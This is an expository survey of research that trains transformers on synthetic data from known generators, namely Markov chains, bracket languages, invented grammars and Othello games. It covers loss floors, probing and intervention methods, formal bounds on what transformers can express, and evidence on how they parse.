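# Synthetic languages and controlled pretraining data for studying language models

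## Why train a model on data from a known generator

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train well-known models on trillions of words from the web, books and code, and nobody fully knows what that text contains or what process produced it. Some researchers instead write a program that generates text by fixed rules, train a model from scratch on the output, and examine what the model has learned. The text may consist of nested brackets, sentences in an invented grammar, biographies of fictional people or arithmetic word problems. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they can calculate the correct prediction at every point, and they know what structure or fact underlies each string.

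The program, or the probability distribution it draws from, is the *generator*. A *controlled pretraining universe* is a fully specified generator whose output makes up a model's whole training set, or a known part of it. (Pretraining is the long first phase of training, before any tuning for particular uses.)

### Next-token training and the transformer

A model takes in text as *tokens*, units from a fixed vocabulary. In web text a token is typically a word or a piece of one; in a synthetic language it is often a single symbol. The training task is always the same: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every token that could come next. An optimizer compares the prediction with the token that did come and shifts the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, so as to make that token slightly more probable. The probability of a whole string is the product of these step-by-step probabilities.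 For the string ABA, with the upright bar read as "given", that is:

$$P(\text{ABA})=P(\text{A})\times P(\text{B}\mid\text{A})\times P(\text{A}\mid\text{AB})$$

A model that got every next-token probability right would match the generator's distribution over whole strings. The training data never includes the generator's rules. For example, strings from an invented grammar come without their parse trees.

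Most models in this field are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this design as a series of additions to a running total. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, usually a list of several hundred numbers or more. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, each with two parts. In the first part, *attention heads* move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, applies a learned linear transformation to their vectors, and adds the weighted average to the current position's vector. The weights depend on how well a "query" computed at the current position matches the "key" computed at each of these positions. The second part, a feedforward network, works on each position separately and adds its output to that position's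 vector.

The running total at each position is the *residual stream*. What an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the total into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The intermediate vectors are the model's *activations*, and researchers can record or alter them while the model runs.

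Attention ignores token order, except that each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones, so most transformers add a *position encoding*. The original GPT models learn one vector for each absolute position. Relative encodings make attention depend on the distance between two tokens, and rotary encodings do this by rotating queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. The choice can greatly affect how well a model learns. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained versions of GPT-2 on invented grammars. On the harder grammars, the version with absolute encodings did worse than the relative and rotary versions, and even worse than one whose heads took fixed, uniform averages of past tokens.

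### Loss and its floor

*Validation loss* is the average negative log-probability a model assigns to each token of unseen text, measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, or 2 raised to the loss if the loss is in bits. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing the result of a fair coin flip.

On text with any randomness in it, the loss cannot reach zero. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) gives the standard decomposition for a source $P$ and a model $Q$:

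$$\text{loss}(Q)=H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

A language model's expected cross-entropy loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the source, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they agree. Researchers can often calculate the entropy of a known generator and subtract it from the loss to find how much the model has left to learn. They can't do this for English because nobody knows its entropy.

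Take a Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one (or, in an order-*n* chain, on the last *n*). Let it have two symbols, A and B, and let it repeat its last symbol with probability 0.9. The entropy per symbol is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

and no model can do better than that on average. Over a long run A and B are equally common, so a model that ignores the previous symbol can only say "one half" each time, and it scores 1 bit. Other mistakes have their own prices:

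| Probability the model gives to a repeat | Loss (bits per symbol) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignores the previous symbol) | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.522 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.469 | 1.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.677 | 1.60 |

*Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) diagnosed training runs by comparing their loss with two reference values, the loss of a model that ignores the past and the lowest achievable expected loss, or floor. The training data came from chains that switch from 0 to 1 with probability $p$ and from 1 to 0 with probability $q$, which gives a floor of $\frac{q\,h(p)+p\,h(q)}{p+q}$, where $h$ is the entropy of a single yes-or-no event. Transformers with two or more layers plateaued at the loss of a model that ignores the past before dropping to the floor. One-layer models sometimes never left the plateau. This happened when $p+q$ exceeded 1 and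 the model used the same weights for its input and output vocabulary. The paper proves that the plateau is a local minimum in this case, meaning that no small change to the weights lowers the loss.

In one setting, with $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$, the loss plateaus at about 0.961 bits, while the floor is 0.893. A researcher who did not know the floor could easily mistake the flat curve for the end of training, even though the model had learned nothing about how one symbol follows another.

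### What web text hides

When the generator is known, researchers know the floor on a model's loss. They can also keep test data separate from training data. Web text may contain a benchmark's questions or close copies of them, a long-standing worry about math benchmarks in particular, but a generator can draw test strings from a space so large that repeats almost never occur, or leave a whole region of that space out of training by rule. Researchers also know the hidden variables behind the data, such as the grammar rule behind a phrase, the state of a process, or the birth date of an invented person. And they can change one property of the data, such as how many times each fact appears, while holding everything else fixed.

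In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu (2025) argues for using data from a known generator by pointing to the failures of ordinary experiments. University groups often compare model designs by training models of about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of natural text. Allen-Zhu found that at this scale, changing only the random seed can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, which is as large as many claimed improvements. The models also fail at very short chains of inference. When told the birth years of three people, and that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, the models can only guess the second group's birth years, so differences in "reasoning" scores between two such models are mostly noise.

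Loss on natural text is a poor measure of individual skills, because the text mixes them. Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a compressed running memory, often reaches a lower perplexity early in training by memorizing quickly, but does badly on complex reasoning. Allen-Zhu proposes a separate generator for each skill, with unlimited data and enough problems of medium difficulty for small models to learn the hard ones. The approach follows physics, which uses frictionless planes and vacuum chambers to remove confounding factors. It assumes that skills can be separated cleanly and that architectures rank the same way once the skills are mixed again. A synthetic experiment alone cannot establish either assumption, and natural text has properties that most generators lack.

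Allen-Zhu and Li had given a different reason, which concerns explanation more than measurement. To show *how* a network does a task, researchers need an algorithm to compare its internals with. No such algorithm exists for most of the impressive abilities of language models, but there is a textbook one for parsing an invented grammar. Researchers can also make the grammar harder in steps and see where the model starts to fail.

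### Ranking languages by the memory they need

A formal language is a set of strings, and a grammar is a set of rewrite rules that produce them. The Chomsky hierarchy, from 1956, provides a scale of difficulty by sorting formal languages by the simplest machine that can recognize them. *Regular* languages need only a fixed number of internal states. Examples are any number of 0s followed by any number of 1s, and the strings of a Markov chain, ignoring their probabilities. *Context-free* languages, such as palindromes and correctly nested brackets, need a stack, a memory that gives access only to its top item. *Context-sensitive* languages, such as the set of strings made of an arbitrary string followed by an exact copy of itself, need a tape that the machine can read and write anywhere, with a length bounded by the input. Each class contains the one before it, and the highest class adds languages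 that need a Turing machine with unlimited tape. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that many linguists place natural language slightly above context-free because some languages have dependencies that cross instead of nesting.

Researchers were already training networks on such languages in the 1990s, before the transformer existed. They used recurrent networks, which take in one symbol at a time and carry forward a state of fixed size. Wiles and Elman trained them on simple counting languages in 1995, and other groups attached external stacks to them. Gers and Schmidhuber reported in 2001 that the LSTM, an improved recurrent design, could learn strings of *n* a's, *n* b's and *n* c's, though only for lengths close to those in training.

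An *out-of-distribution* test uses data from a setting that the training data did not cover. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) ran such tests systematically in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, training 20,910 models on 15 tasks and scoring them on strings longer than any in training. Plain recurrent networks and transformers failed on tasks above the regular level of the Chomsky hierarchy. LSTMs could also solve tasks that need counting, and only networks with a built-in stack or tape solved tasks beyond these. More training data did not help, even when the model fitted its training strings perfectly.

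Allen-Zhu avoids testing at new lengths when comparing designs, arguing that success there varies too much with the random seed and the order of the data. Delétang and colleagues handle this variation by reporting the best of ten seeds. That suits their question of whether a design can find the general rule at all, but it does not show how reliably the design does so.

### One experiment from start to finish

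A typical study has five steps: write the generator, train a model from scratch, test it on held-out and out-of-distribution samples, probe its activations, and intervene on them. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) followed all five steps using the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color.

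The generator produced 20 million Othello games by choosing random legal moves. Each game was written as a sequence of moves, using a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. The model, Othello-GPT, was an eight-layer transformer with randomly initialized weights. Its training data did not include the board, the rules, or any indication that square C4 is next to B4.

On held-out games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the same network before training. To rule out memorization, the team removed from the training data every game that begins with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of the game tree, and trained again. The error rate on games the model had not seen was 0.02%. Some test boards may have come up in training, since different orders of moves can lead to the same position, but the model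 gets only move lists, and the test games' lists were new.

The next experiment used *probes*, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations to test what information the activations carry. Each probe classified a given square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network.

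For the intervention, the team adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then let the computation continue. If the model uses this internal board to choose its moves, its predictions should become the legal moves of the altered position, and they almost entirely did. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors relative to those legal moves, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

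### What a probe can show

It is easy to read too much into a probe's accuracy. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether an accuracy of 87.8 is high or low, which can't be determined from the number alone. Even a random network preserves much of the information in its input, which is why Li and colleagues probed an untrained one. A flexible probe may also learn the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed also training the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels reflects its capacity to memorize.

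Simple probes have the opposite weakness and can miss information that a model represents, as happened with Othello-GPT. In 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes exceeded 99% accuracy from the fourth layer on, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). The model had represented the board linearly all along, but the first team's linear probes missed this because they labeled squares by color. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that information is absent.

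*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) adds a stricter baseline, the accuracy with which simple features of the input predict the target without the model. For Othello, a classifier that is given who placed each disc but does not compute captures gets 80% of squares right. The linear black-or-white probe got 74%, so it gave no evidence that the model computes captures. The "mine or yours" probe reached 99% against a baseline of 81%, which is still evidence that it does. The upper limit is 100% here because the moves determine the board. Activations cannot hold more information about the board than the moves do, so a good probe score shows that the model has put that information into an accessible form.

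Finding a property in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a certain property was useless for the task, and found that probes could sometimes still read the property off the activations. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers edit its activations with the guidance of a probe, or use *activation patching*, in which they copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The two runs give the target answer different probabilities, and the usual score is the share of that difference that the copied activation restores (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

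Interventions can also mislead. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) notes that an edit may leave traces of the property it should remove or damage correlated properties. A known generator makes such faults easier to catch. After Li and colleagues edited a model's activations to change a square on the board, the rules of Othello determined exactly which moves the model should predict, and careless damage to the activations would have been unlikely to produce those predictions. For a model of English, no program can list the correct continuations after an edit.

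## Bracket languages and the algorithms transformers learn for them

The correct continuations of a string of nested brackets are easy to list. Any opening bracket can come next, and so can the closing bracket that matches the most recent unclosed one. That opening bracket may be hundreds of tokens back, so a model cannot rely on local patterns alone.

### The languages

*k-Dyck* is the language of correctly nested brackets with $k$ types. One rule generates it:

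$$X \to \varepsilon \;\mid\; \langle_i\, X\, \rangle_i\, X$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the empty string and $i$ is any of the $k$ types. With round and square brackets, `([])[]` is in 2-Dyck and `([)]` is not. The standard way to check a string is to put each opening bracket on a stack and, at each closing bracket, remove the top one and check that the types match. The *depth* at a position is the height of the stack, or the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. *Bounded* k-Dyck contains only the k-Dyck strings whose depth never exceeds a limit $D$. For example, $D=2$ allows `([])[]` but excludes `([()])`.

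In *k-Shuffle Dyck*, each type of bracket has to balance on its own, but different types may cross, so `([)]` is valid. The string `])[(` is still invalid, because its brackets close before they open. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) treats crossing brackets as a model of the crossing dependencies in languages such as Swiss German.

Brackets can stand in for nesting in general because of the Chomsky–Schützenberger theorem of 1959. Under this theorem, any context-free language can be made from some k-Dyck language (the correctly nested strings of k types of brackets) by keeping only the strings that also belong to a certain regular language, then relabeling or deleting symbols. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that Dyck languages with limited nesting depth are closer to human language,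 since people rarely embed clauses more than three deep.

### One bracket type needs only counting

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-layer transformer that recognizes 1-Dyck. It codes each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. A head in the first layer gives equal weight to every position up to the current one, so its output at position $i$ is the average of these numbers. This average is the depth divided by $i$, so it has the same sign as the depth. The feedforward network then outputs zero where the depth is zero or more, and a positive error where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. A head in the second layer averages the errors. The string is valid if the average error and the depth are zero at the last position.

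The string `())(()` has three opening and three closing brackets, so its final depth is zero. But at position 3 the depth is −1, which produces an error of 1/3, and the second layer carries that error to the end.

With two bracket types, depth is not enough to determine which closing bracket is valid. The prefixes `([` and `[(` have the same depth and the same counts, but they need different closing brackets.

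### Matching brackets by depth

Yao and colleagues solved this for bounded k-Dyck with a two-layer transformer whose weights they worked out by hand. The first layer again uses uniform attention to compute depth divided by position. Its feedforward network, with the help of layer normalization (a step that rescales each vector to a standard size), removes the division and turns the depth $d$ into a direction in the plane:

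$$\mathbf{d}=(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta),\qquad \theta=\arctan\frac{d}{D+2-d}$$

Each depth from 0 to $D$ gets its own angle, so two of these vectors have a dot product of 1 if the depths are equal and a smaller one otherwise. A head in the second layer uses this to find the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. From position $i$, it gives position $j$ the score

$$20D^2\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)+\frac{j}{n}+2o_j$$

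where $n$ is the length of the string and $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The first term outweighs the others unless the depths agree. The last term rules out closing brackets, and $j/n$ breaks ties in favor of later positions. All of the head's attention goes to the highest score.

Take the prefix `([]` of the string `([])`, with $D=2$ and $n=4$, leaving aside the marker that opens every string:

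| Position | Bracket | Depth | Depth ÷ position | Angle | Score from position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 1 | 18.4° | 82.25 |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 1 | 45.0° | 74.05 |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | 1/3 | 18.4° | 80.75 |

Positions 1 and 2 have the same ratio but different depths, so the network has to undo the division before it can match anything. At position 3 the square brackets have canceled, the depth is back to 1, and the round bracket at position 1 gets the highest score. The second feedforward network can then predict a closing round bracket or, since the depth is still below the limit, any opening bracket. When the depth is 0, the head attends to the start marker instead, and the string may end.

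A transformer needs only two layers for any $k$ and $D$, and its memory per token grows only with $\log k$, while a recurrent network needs memory proportional to $D\log k$. However, the transformer's numerical precision has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length.

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Yao and colleagues therefore trained transformers on strings of up to 700 tokens, with eight bracket types and a depth limit of 10, and tested them on strings of up to 1,400. At the training lengths, models with two or more layers predicted closing brackets almost perfectly with all three position encodings. On the longer strings, models that received the position as a single number, as in the construction, still predicted them almost perfectly, but models with learned or sine-wave encodings failed. The single-number encoding did worse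 on English Wikipedia text, where it ended with a validation loss of 1.55, against 1.31 for learned encodings.

### Upper and lower bounds

In 2020 Hahn proved that a transformer with *hard attention*, in which each head copies from exactly one position, cannot recognize k-Dyck of unlimited depth, even with one bracket type. This result does not apply to the counting method, which averages over many positions. Hahn also showed a limit for ordinary soft attention. Changing one bracket moves an average over $n$ positions by only about $1/n$, so a network whose output cannot change faster than some fixed rate cannot predict k-Dyck perfectly. Yao and colleagues avoid the first limit by bounding the depth, and the second by using layer normalization, which can magnify small differences by a factor that grows with $n$.

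Later work places the abilities of transformers between two formal systems. The upper bound is FO(M), first-order logic with an added quantifier for "at least half of the positions". *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows how to translate any transformer whose precision grows with $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length, into an FO(M) formula, so these transformers cannot recognize a language that FO(M) cannot define. The lower bound is C-RASP, a small programming language that moves information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet a condition. A uniform attention head can do each such count, so a transformer can carry out any C-RASP program.

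1-Dyck has a short C-RASP program, which is the counting method again:

$$\text{depth}(n)=0\quad\text{and}\quad \#\{\,i\le n:\ \text{depth}(i)<0\,\}=0$$

For k-Shuffle Dyck, the program applies the same two conditions to each bracket type separately. This makes k-Shuffle Dyck easier than k-Dyck by this measure, although it is higher in the Chomsky hierarchy.

Hu and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program recognizes k-Dyck with two or more bracket types. Suppose Alice holds the first half of a string and Bob the second, and Bob must decide whether the whole string is valid. If the language is in C-RASP, Alice only ever needs to send roughly $\log n$ bits, because her message is essentially a fixed number of counts. But if Alice's half is $n$ opening brackets, each of the $k^n$ possible halves needs a different second half to close it, so she has to send the entire sequence, which takes $n\log_2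 k$ bits. In k-Shuffle Dyck, the order of these brackets doesn't matter, so Alice only needs to send $k$ counts.

FO(M) can define k-Dyck because its formulas can compare two positions at once, such as a closing bracket and a possible partner. k-Dyck with unlimited depth therefore falls between the two bounds, which leave open whether a transformer can express it. Bounding the depth removes the obstacle in the proof, because Alice then has at most $D$ open brackets to report. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) proves that bounded k-Dyck is in C-RASP for any number of types.

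### Predicting success on longer strings

C-RASP has attracted interest mainly because it seems to predict *length generalization*, meaning success on strings longer than any in training. A C-RASP program of fixed size works at every length, whereas a solution tied to particular positions needs new parts as strings grow. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves a version of this idea for an idealized learner that always picks the simplest transformer that fits all strings up to some length. If the task has a C-RASP program, this learner will eventually be right on longer strings too. Hu and colleagues relied on this link when they chose bracket languages to train on before natural text.

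Training may not find the simplest solution, so the prediction has to be tested. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports that models generalized to much longer strings on the regular languages in C-RASP, while their accuracy collapsed past the training length on regular languages outside it.

Altabaa and colleagues ran a broader test, training on inputs of size 8 to 32 and testing up to 256, with three model sizes, nine position encodings and five random seeds. They counted a task as solved if at least one of these 135 models scored 90% or more at every size, so success means that training can find a general solution, though it may not usually do so. C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of 16 outcomes, and the next best of the seven theories they compared predicted 10. As C-RASP implies, at least one model generalized on unlimited 1-Dyck and none did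 on unlimited 2-Dyck.

Two of the three misses were bounded 1-Dyck and bounded 2-Dyck, which C-RASP classes as easy but on which every model failed. Yao and colleagues got nearly perfect results on bounded languages, but they doubled the length and scored closing brackets one at a time, while Altabaa and colleagues multiplied the length by eight and gave credit only if the whole output sequence was right. The third miss was a task on which some models generalized even though it requires a lookup by content, which C-RASP cannot express compactly. The model must find an earlier copy of a token and report what followed it.

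### Many solutions to the same task

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, reported attention maps that resembled a stack. In the construction of Yao and colleagues, the second layer attends to the last open bracket at each position, which seemed to explain the resemblance. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, found that trained models often attend differently.

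In one experiment, two-layer, one-head transformers were trained on 2-Dyck with a depth limit of 4 and strings shorter than 28 tokens. All of them reached at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack, and the patterns changed with the random seed. Over 40 seeds, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns on a test prefix was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for attention patterns drawn at random.

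Their theory explains this freedom. For a two-layer model whose first layer passes on only bracket type and depth, they prove that perfect prediction at every length depends on a *balance condition*, which requires the two brackets of a matched pair to cancel in the second layer's attention output. Otherwise, enough inserted matched pairs could together outweigh the open brackets that matter. Many attention patterns, including uniform attention, meet this condition. Once the matched pairs cancel, only the open brackets remain in the sum, each labeled with its type and depth, and the feedforward network can identify the deepest one. Models with attention fixed to be uniform exceeded 99% accuracy, although their algorithm cannot be inferred from their attention maps.

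Inspecting a single weight matrix can also mislead. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers made by deleting weights from the same large random network can share any given weight matrix and still compute different functions. They also used the balance condition to improve the trained models' poor performance on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, by adding a penalty for predictions that changed when a balanced block was placed in front of the string.

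*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) did find stack-like attention, using 20 to 40 bracket types and depth limits of 10 to 18. In the main models, the second layer put about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket. Blocking that link lowered accuracy on pairs at least 10 positions apart by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about 1 point. Task size may explain why this result differs from Wen and colleagues'. Two bracket types and a depth of 4 allow only 31 possible stacks, few enough for a feedforward network to identify each one from a sum, whereas 20 types and a depth of 10 allow more than 10 trillion, which favors looking up the matching bracket directly. However, a model trained with one of Sharma and colleagues' extra seeds reached similar accuracy with the lookup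 in the first layer.

Sharma and colleagues also trained a probe that partly recovered depth from the activations (its correlation with true depth was 0.67 in the base model). Deleting the directions the probe found barely changed the predictions, but the models may still use depth, because the probe read the last layer's output, after the lookup is over. Removing probe-derived directions from the queries and keys that drive the lookup cut attention to the right bracket by about 0.8 or more, so this kind of information probably does help the models find that bracket.

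Models can also learn different rules from the same data. *Patterning* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which transformers classified strings of parentheses as balanced or not. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could reach perfect training accuracy by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two totals. On strings such as `())(`, which has equal totals but is not properly nested, the models split into two groups, one for each rule. The architecture, the regularization and the random starting weights all affected how many models followed each rule.

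### When a simplified model stops matching

Researchers often try to understand a network by studying a simplified version of it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on two-layer transformers trained on 20 bracket types with a depth limit of 10. These models had learned something close to the depth-matching construction. The team compressed the second layer's queries and keys to a few dimensions and checked whether the predictions stayed the same.

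With four dimensions, the compressed model agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the compressed model often disagreed with it. The main dimensions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but miss finer distinctions that matter on unfamiliar strings.

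The team also replaced the second layer's attention with a version that puts all its weight on the top-scoring position. This simplified model matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better than the original's accuracy of about 75%. Someone studying it would have overestimated how well the original generalizes, whereas the compressed model would have led them to underestimate it.

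Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. Compressed attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, and the gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for keywords and spaces. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

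## How transformers recover the hidden tree of a grammar

A closing bracket marks the end of a phrase and shows what kind of phrase it was. Most grammars provide no such markers, so a parser has to work out from the symbols alone where each phrase begins and ends. Experiments with invented grammars test whether a transformer trained only on strings learns to do the same.

### A grammar with three rules

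A *probabilistic context-free grammar* (PCFG) expands a root symbol into a string by rewrite rules, each with a probability. Symbols that still need rewriting are *nonterminals*, and the symbols of the finished string are *terminals*. Take a grammar with root S, one other nonterminal, A, and three rules:

$$S\to A\,A\ \ (1)\qquad A\to a\,b\ \ (0.6)\qquad A\to a\,b\,a\ \ (0.4)$$

Generating a string means rewriting S as two A's, then choosing a rule for each A independently. If the first A becomes `aba` and the second becomes `ab`, the string is `abaab`, with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The hidden tree has S at the top, the two A's below it and the letters at the bottom.

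Every string in the language starts with `aba`, and the third letter may either end the first A or start the second. This is called *local ambiguity*. Here the next letter resolves it. If it is `b` (probability 0.6), the second A has already begun, and if it is `a` (probability 0.4), the first A had three letters. In a larger grammar, the symbol that resolves the ambiguity may be far away, and the number of possible trees can grow exponentially with the length of the string.

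Parsers avoid listing all these trees by *dynamic programming*, which solves small subproblems, stores the answers and builds larger answers from them. The parser fills in a table that records which symbol can produce the terminals from position $i$ to position $j$. For `abaab`, the entries for nonterminals are:

| Positions | Letters | Symbol | In the final tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | `ab` | A | No |
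| 1–3 | `aba` | A | Yes |
| 4–5 | `ab` | A | Yes |
| 1–5 | `abaab` | S | Yes |

The first entry is a dead end, because no A can produce the remaining letters, `aab`. For a fixed grammar, the work grows only as the cube of the string's length.

The *inside algorithm* fills the same table with probabilities. When every rule has two symbols on its right-hand side, the probability that $X$ produces positions $i$ to $j$ is

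$$\alpha(X,i,j)=\sum_{Y,Z}\sum_{k=i}^{j-1}P(X\to Y Z)\,\alpha(Y,i,k)\,\alpha(Z,k+1,j)$$

A second pass computes the *outside* probability, which is the probability of generating everything around a span, with an $X$ in place of the span. Multiplying the inside and outside probabilities gives the probability of generating the string with an $X$ over exactly that span. The dead end above has an inside probability of 0.6 and an outside probability of 0, so the product is 0.

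### Learning deliberately ambiguous grammars

Allen-Zhu and Li designed a family of grammars, cfg3, in which nearby tokens rarely determine the parse. The hard versions have seven levels, with the root at level 1, the tokens at level 7 and only three symbols on each level below the root. Each nonterminal has two to four equally likely rules, each of which rewrites it as two or three symbols of the next level. With so few symbols, the same short sequences appear under many different parents, which makes the strings ambiguous.

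A string can reach $3^6=729$ tokens, and the median length in the hardest grammar, cfg3f, is 247. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that cfg3f has more than $10^{80}$ valid strings, a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{140}$ possible strings of 300 or more tokens. They trained versions of GPT-2 small (12 layers, 86 million parameters) on 4.9 billion tokens of freshly generated strings. They trained each model only once, so their results do not measure the effect of the random seed.

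They tested accuracy by having the models generate strings, either from scratch or from the first 50 tokens, and checking the results with a dynamic-programming parser. The models usually produced valid strings, except for the absolute-encoding version on the two hardest grammars. To rule out memorization, they also sampled 20,000 of the models' expansions of a symbol over four levels of the tree. None repeated, which implies roughly $20{,}000^2$, or 400 million, possible expansions, more than the number of parameters in the model.

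The strictest test compared the models' next-token probabilities with the true ones. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token (lower is better):

| Attention | cfg3b (easiest of the five) | cfg3f (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute encoding | 0.00008 | 0.00455 |
| Relative encoding | 0.00011 | 0.00043 |
| Rotary encoding | 0.00009 | 0.00060 |
| Learned weights that depend only on distance | 0.00009 | 0.00093 |
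| Fixed uniform averages | 0.00004 | 0.00112 |

The position encoding hardly matters on cfg3b, but on cfg3f the error is about ten times higher with absolute encodings than with relative ones. Attention in the trained models depended mainly on the distance between tokens, even with absolute encodings. A model with absolute encodings has to learn these distances from separate vectors for each position, which probably explains its higher error.

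The gap also appeared when Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each terminal with a random word from a set, much as "noun" stands for many English words. With 90 words and overlapping sets, the relative version produced valid strings 92 to 98% of the time, compared with 70 to 75% for the absolute version. Words from the same set had similar embeddings, although the training data didn't show which set a word came from.

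### Labels at the ends of phrases

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the models had recovered the tree by training linear probes on the last layer to predict each token's ancestor at every level. On cfg3f, the probes were right 100% of the time for the level just above the tokens and about 93% for the two levels nearest the root. The same probes on an untrained network scored 71% for the lowest level and 59 to 69% for the top two.

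These probes could use activations from the whole string because the start of a phrase often does not determine what the phrase will be. The activations at a phrase's last token and its immediate neighbors were enough to identify the phrase. Probes also found phrase boundaries with at least 98.8% accuracy at each level in the relative version. This is weak evidence near the root, because few tokens end such large phrases and an untrained network scored 99.4%.

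The attention weights fit this storage scheme. After subtracting the average attention for each distance, Allen-Zhu and Li found that tokens at the ends of phrases attended more to the nearest earlier phrase ends. A dynamic-programming parser would need such links. In the toy example, it finds S over positions 1–5 by combining an A over 1–3 with an A over 4–5, so if each label is stored at the end of its phrase, the network must move information from position 3 to position 5. Predicting the next token requires similar links because the possible continuations depend on which larger phrases are still incomplete.

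### How far the dynamic-programming claim goes

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models largely mimic dynamic programming. They do not identify a particular procedure, because a parser can fill in the table in exponentially many ways. Their evidence is correlational, since they recorded activations and attention but did not edit them. They also probed only for entries on the correct tree, whereas a full table would include dead ends like the A over positions 1–2.

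The model with fixed uniform averages cannot direct attention to phrase ends, yet probes on cfg3f identified the two levels nearest the root just as well, about 93% of the time. Recovering most of the tree therefore does not require attention between phrase ends. Such attention may still help with exact probabilities, on which the relative version did better.

In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) study masked models such as BERT, which predict a missing word from the text on both sides. They prove that, for text from a PCFG, the inside and outside probabilities together give the best possible predictions. They also construct a transformer that computes these probabilities exactly, using one layer per span length in each pass and one attention head per nonterminal.

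For a grammar extracted from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences, this design needs about 50 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and vectors of 80,000 numbers to handle a 25-word sentence. BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. By tracking only the most common nonterminals and compressing their probabilities, Zhao and colleagues cut the heads to 15 per layer. The parsing score fell from 78.8 to 71.3. (The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases found.)

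They then trained masked models on text generated from the English grammar. Probes on the 12-layer model recovered trees with an F1 of 74, against 82 for the exact algorithm and less than 41 for probes on the input embeddings. Other probes estimated the span probabilities, and the correlation between their estimates and the true values was 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans. A three-layer model did almost as well on both tests, though it is far too shallow for a procedure that handles one span length per layer, so it must be using an approximation or a more parallel method. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) describes a parallel method whose number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, but models may not learn it in training.

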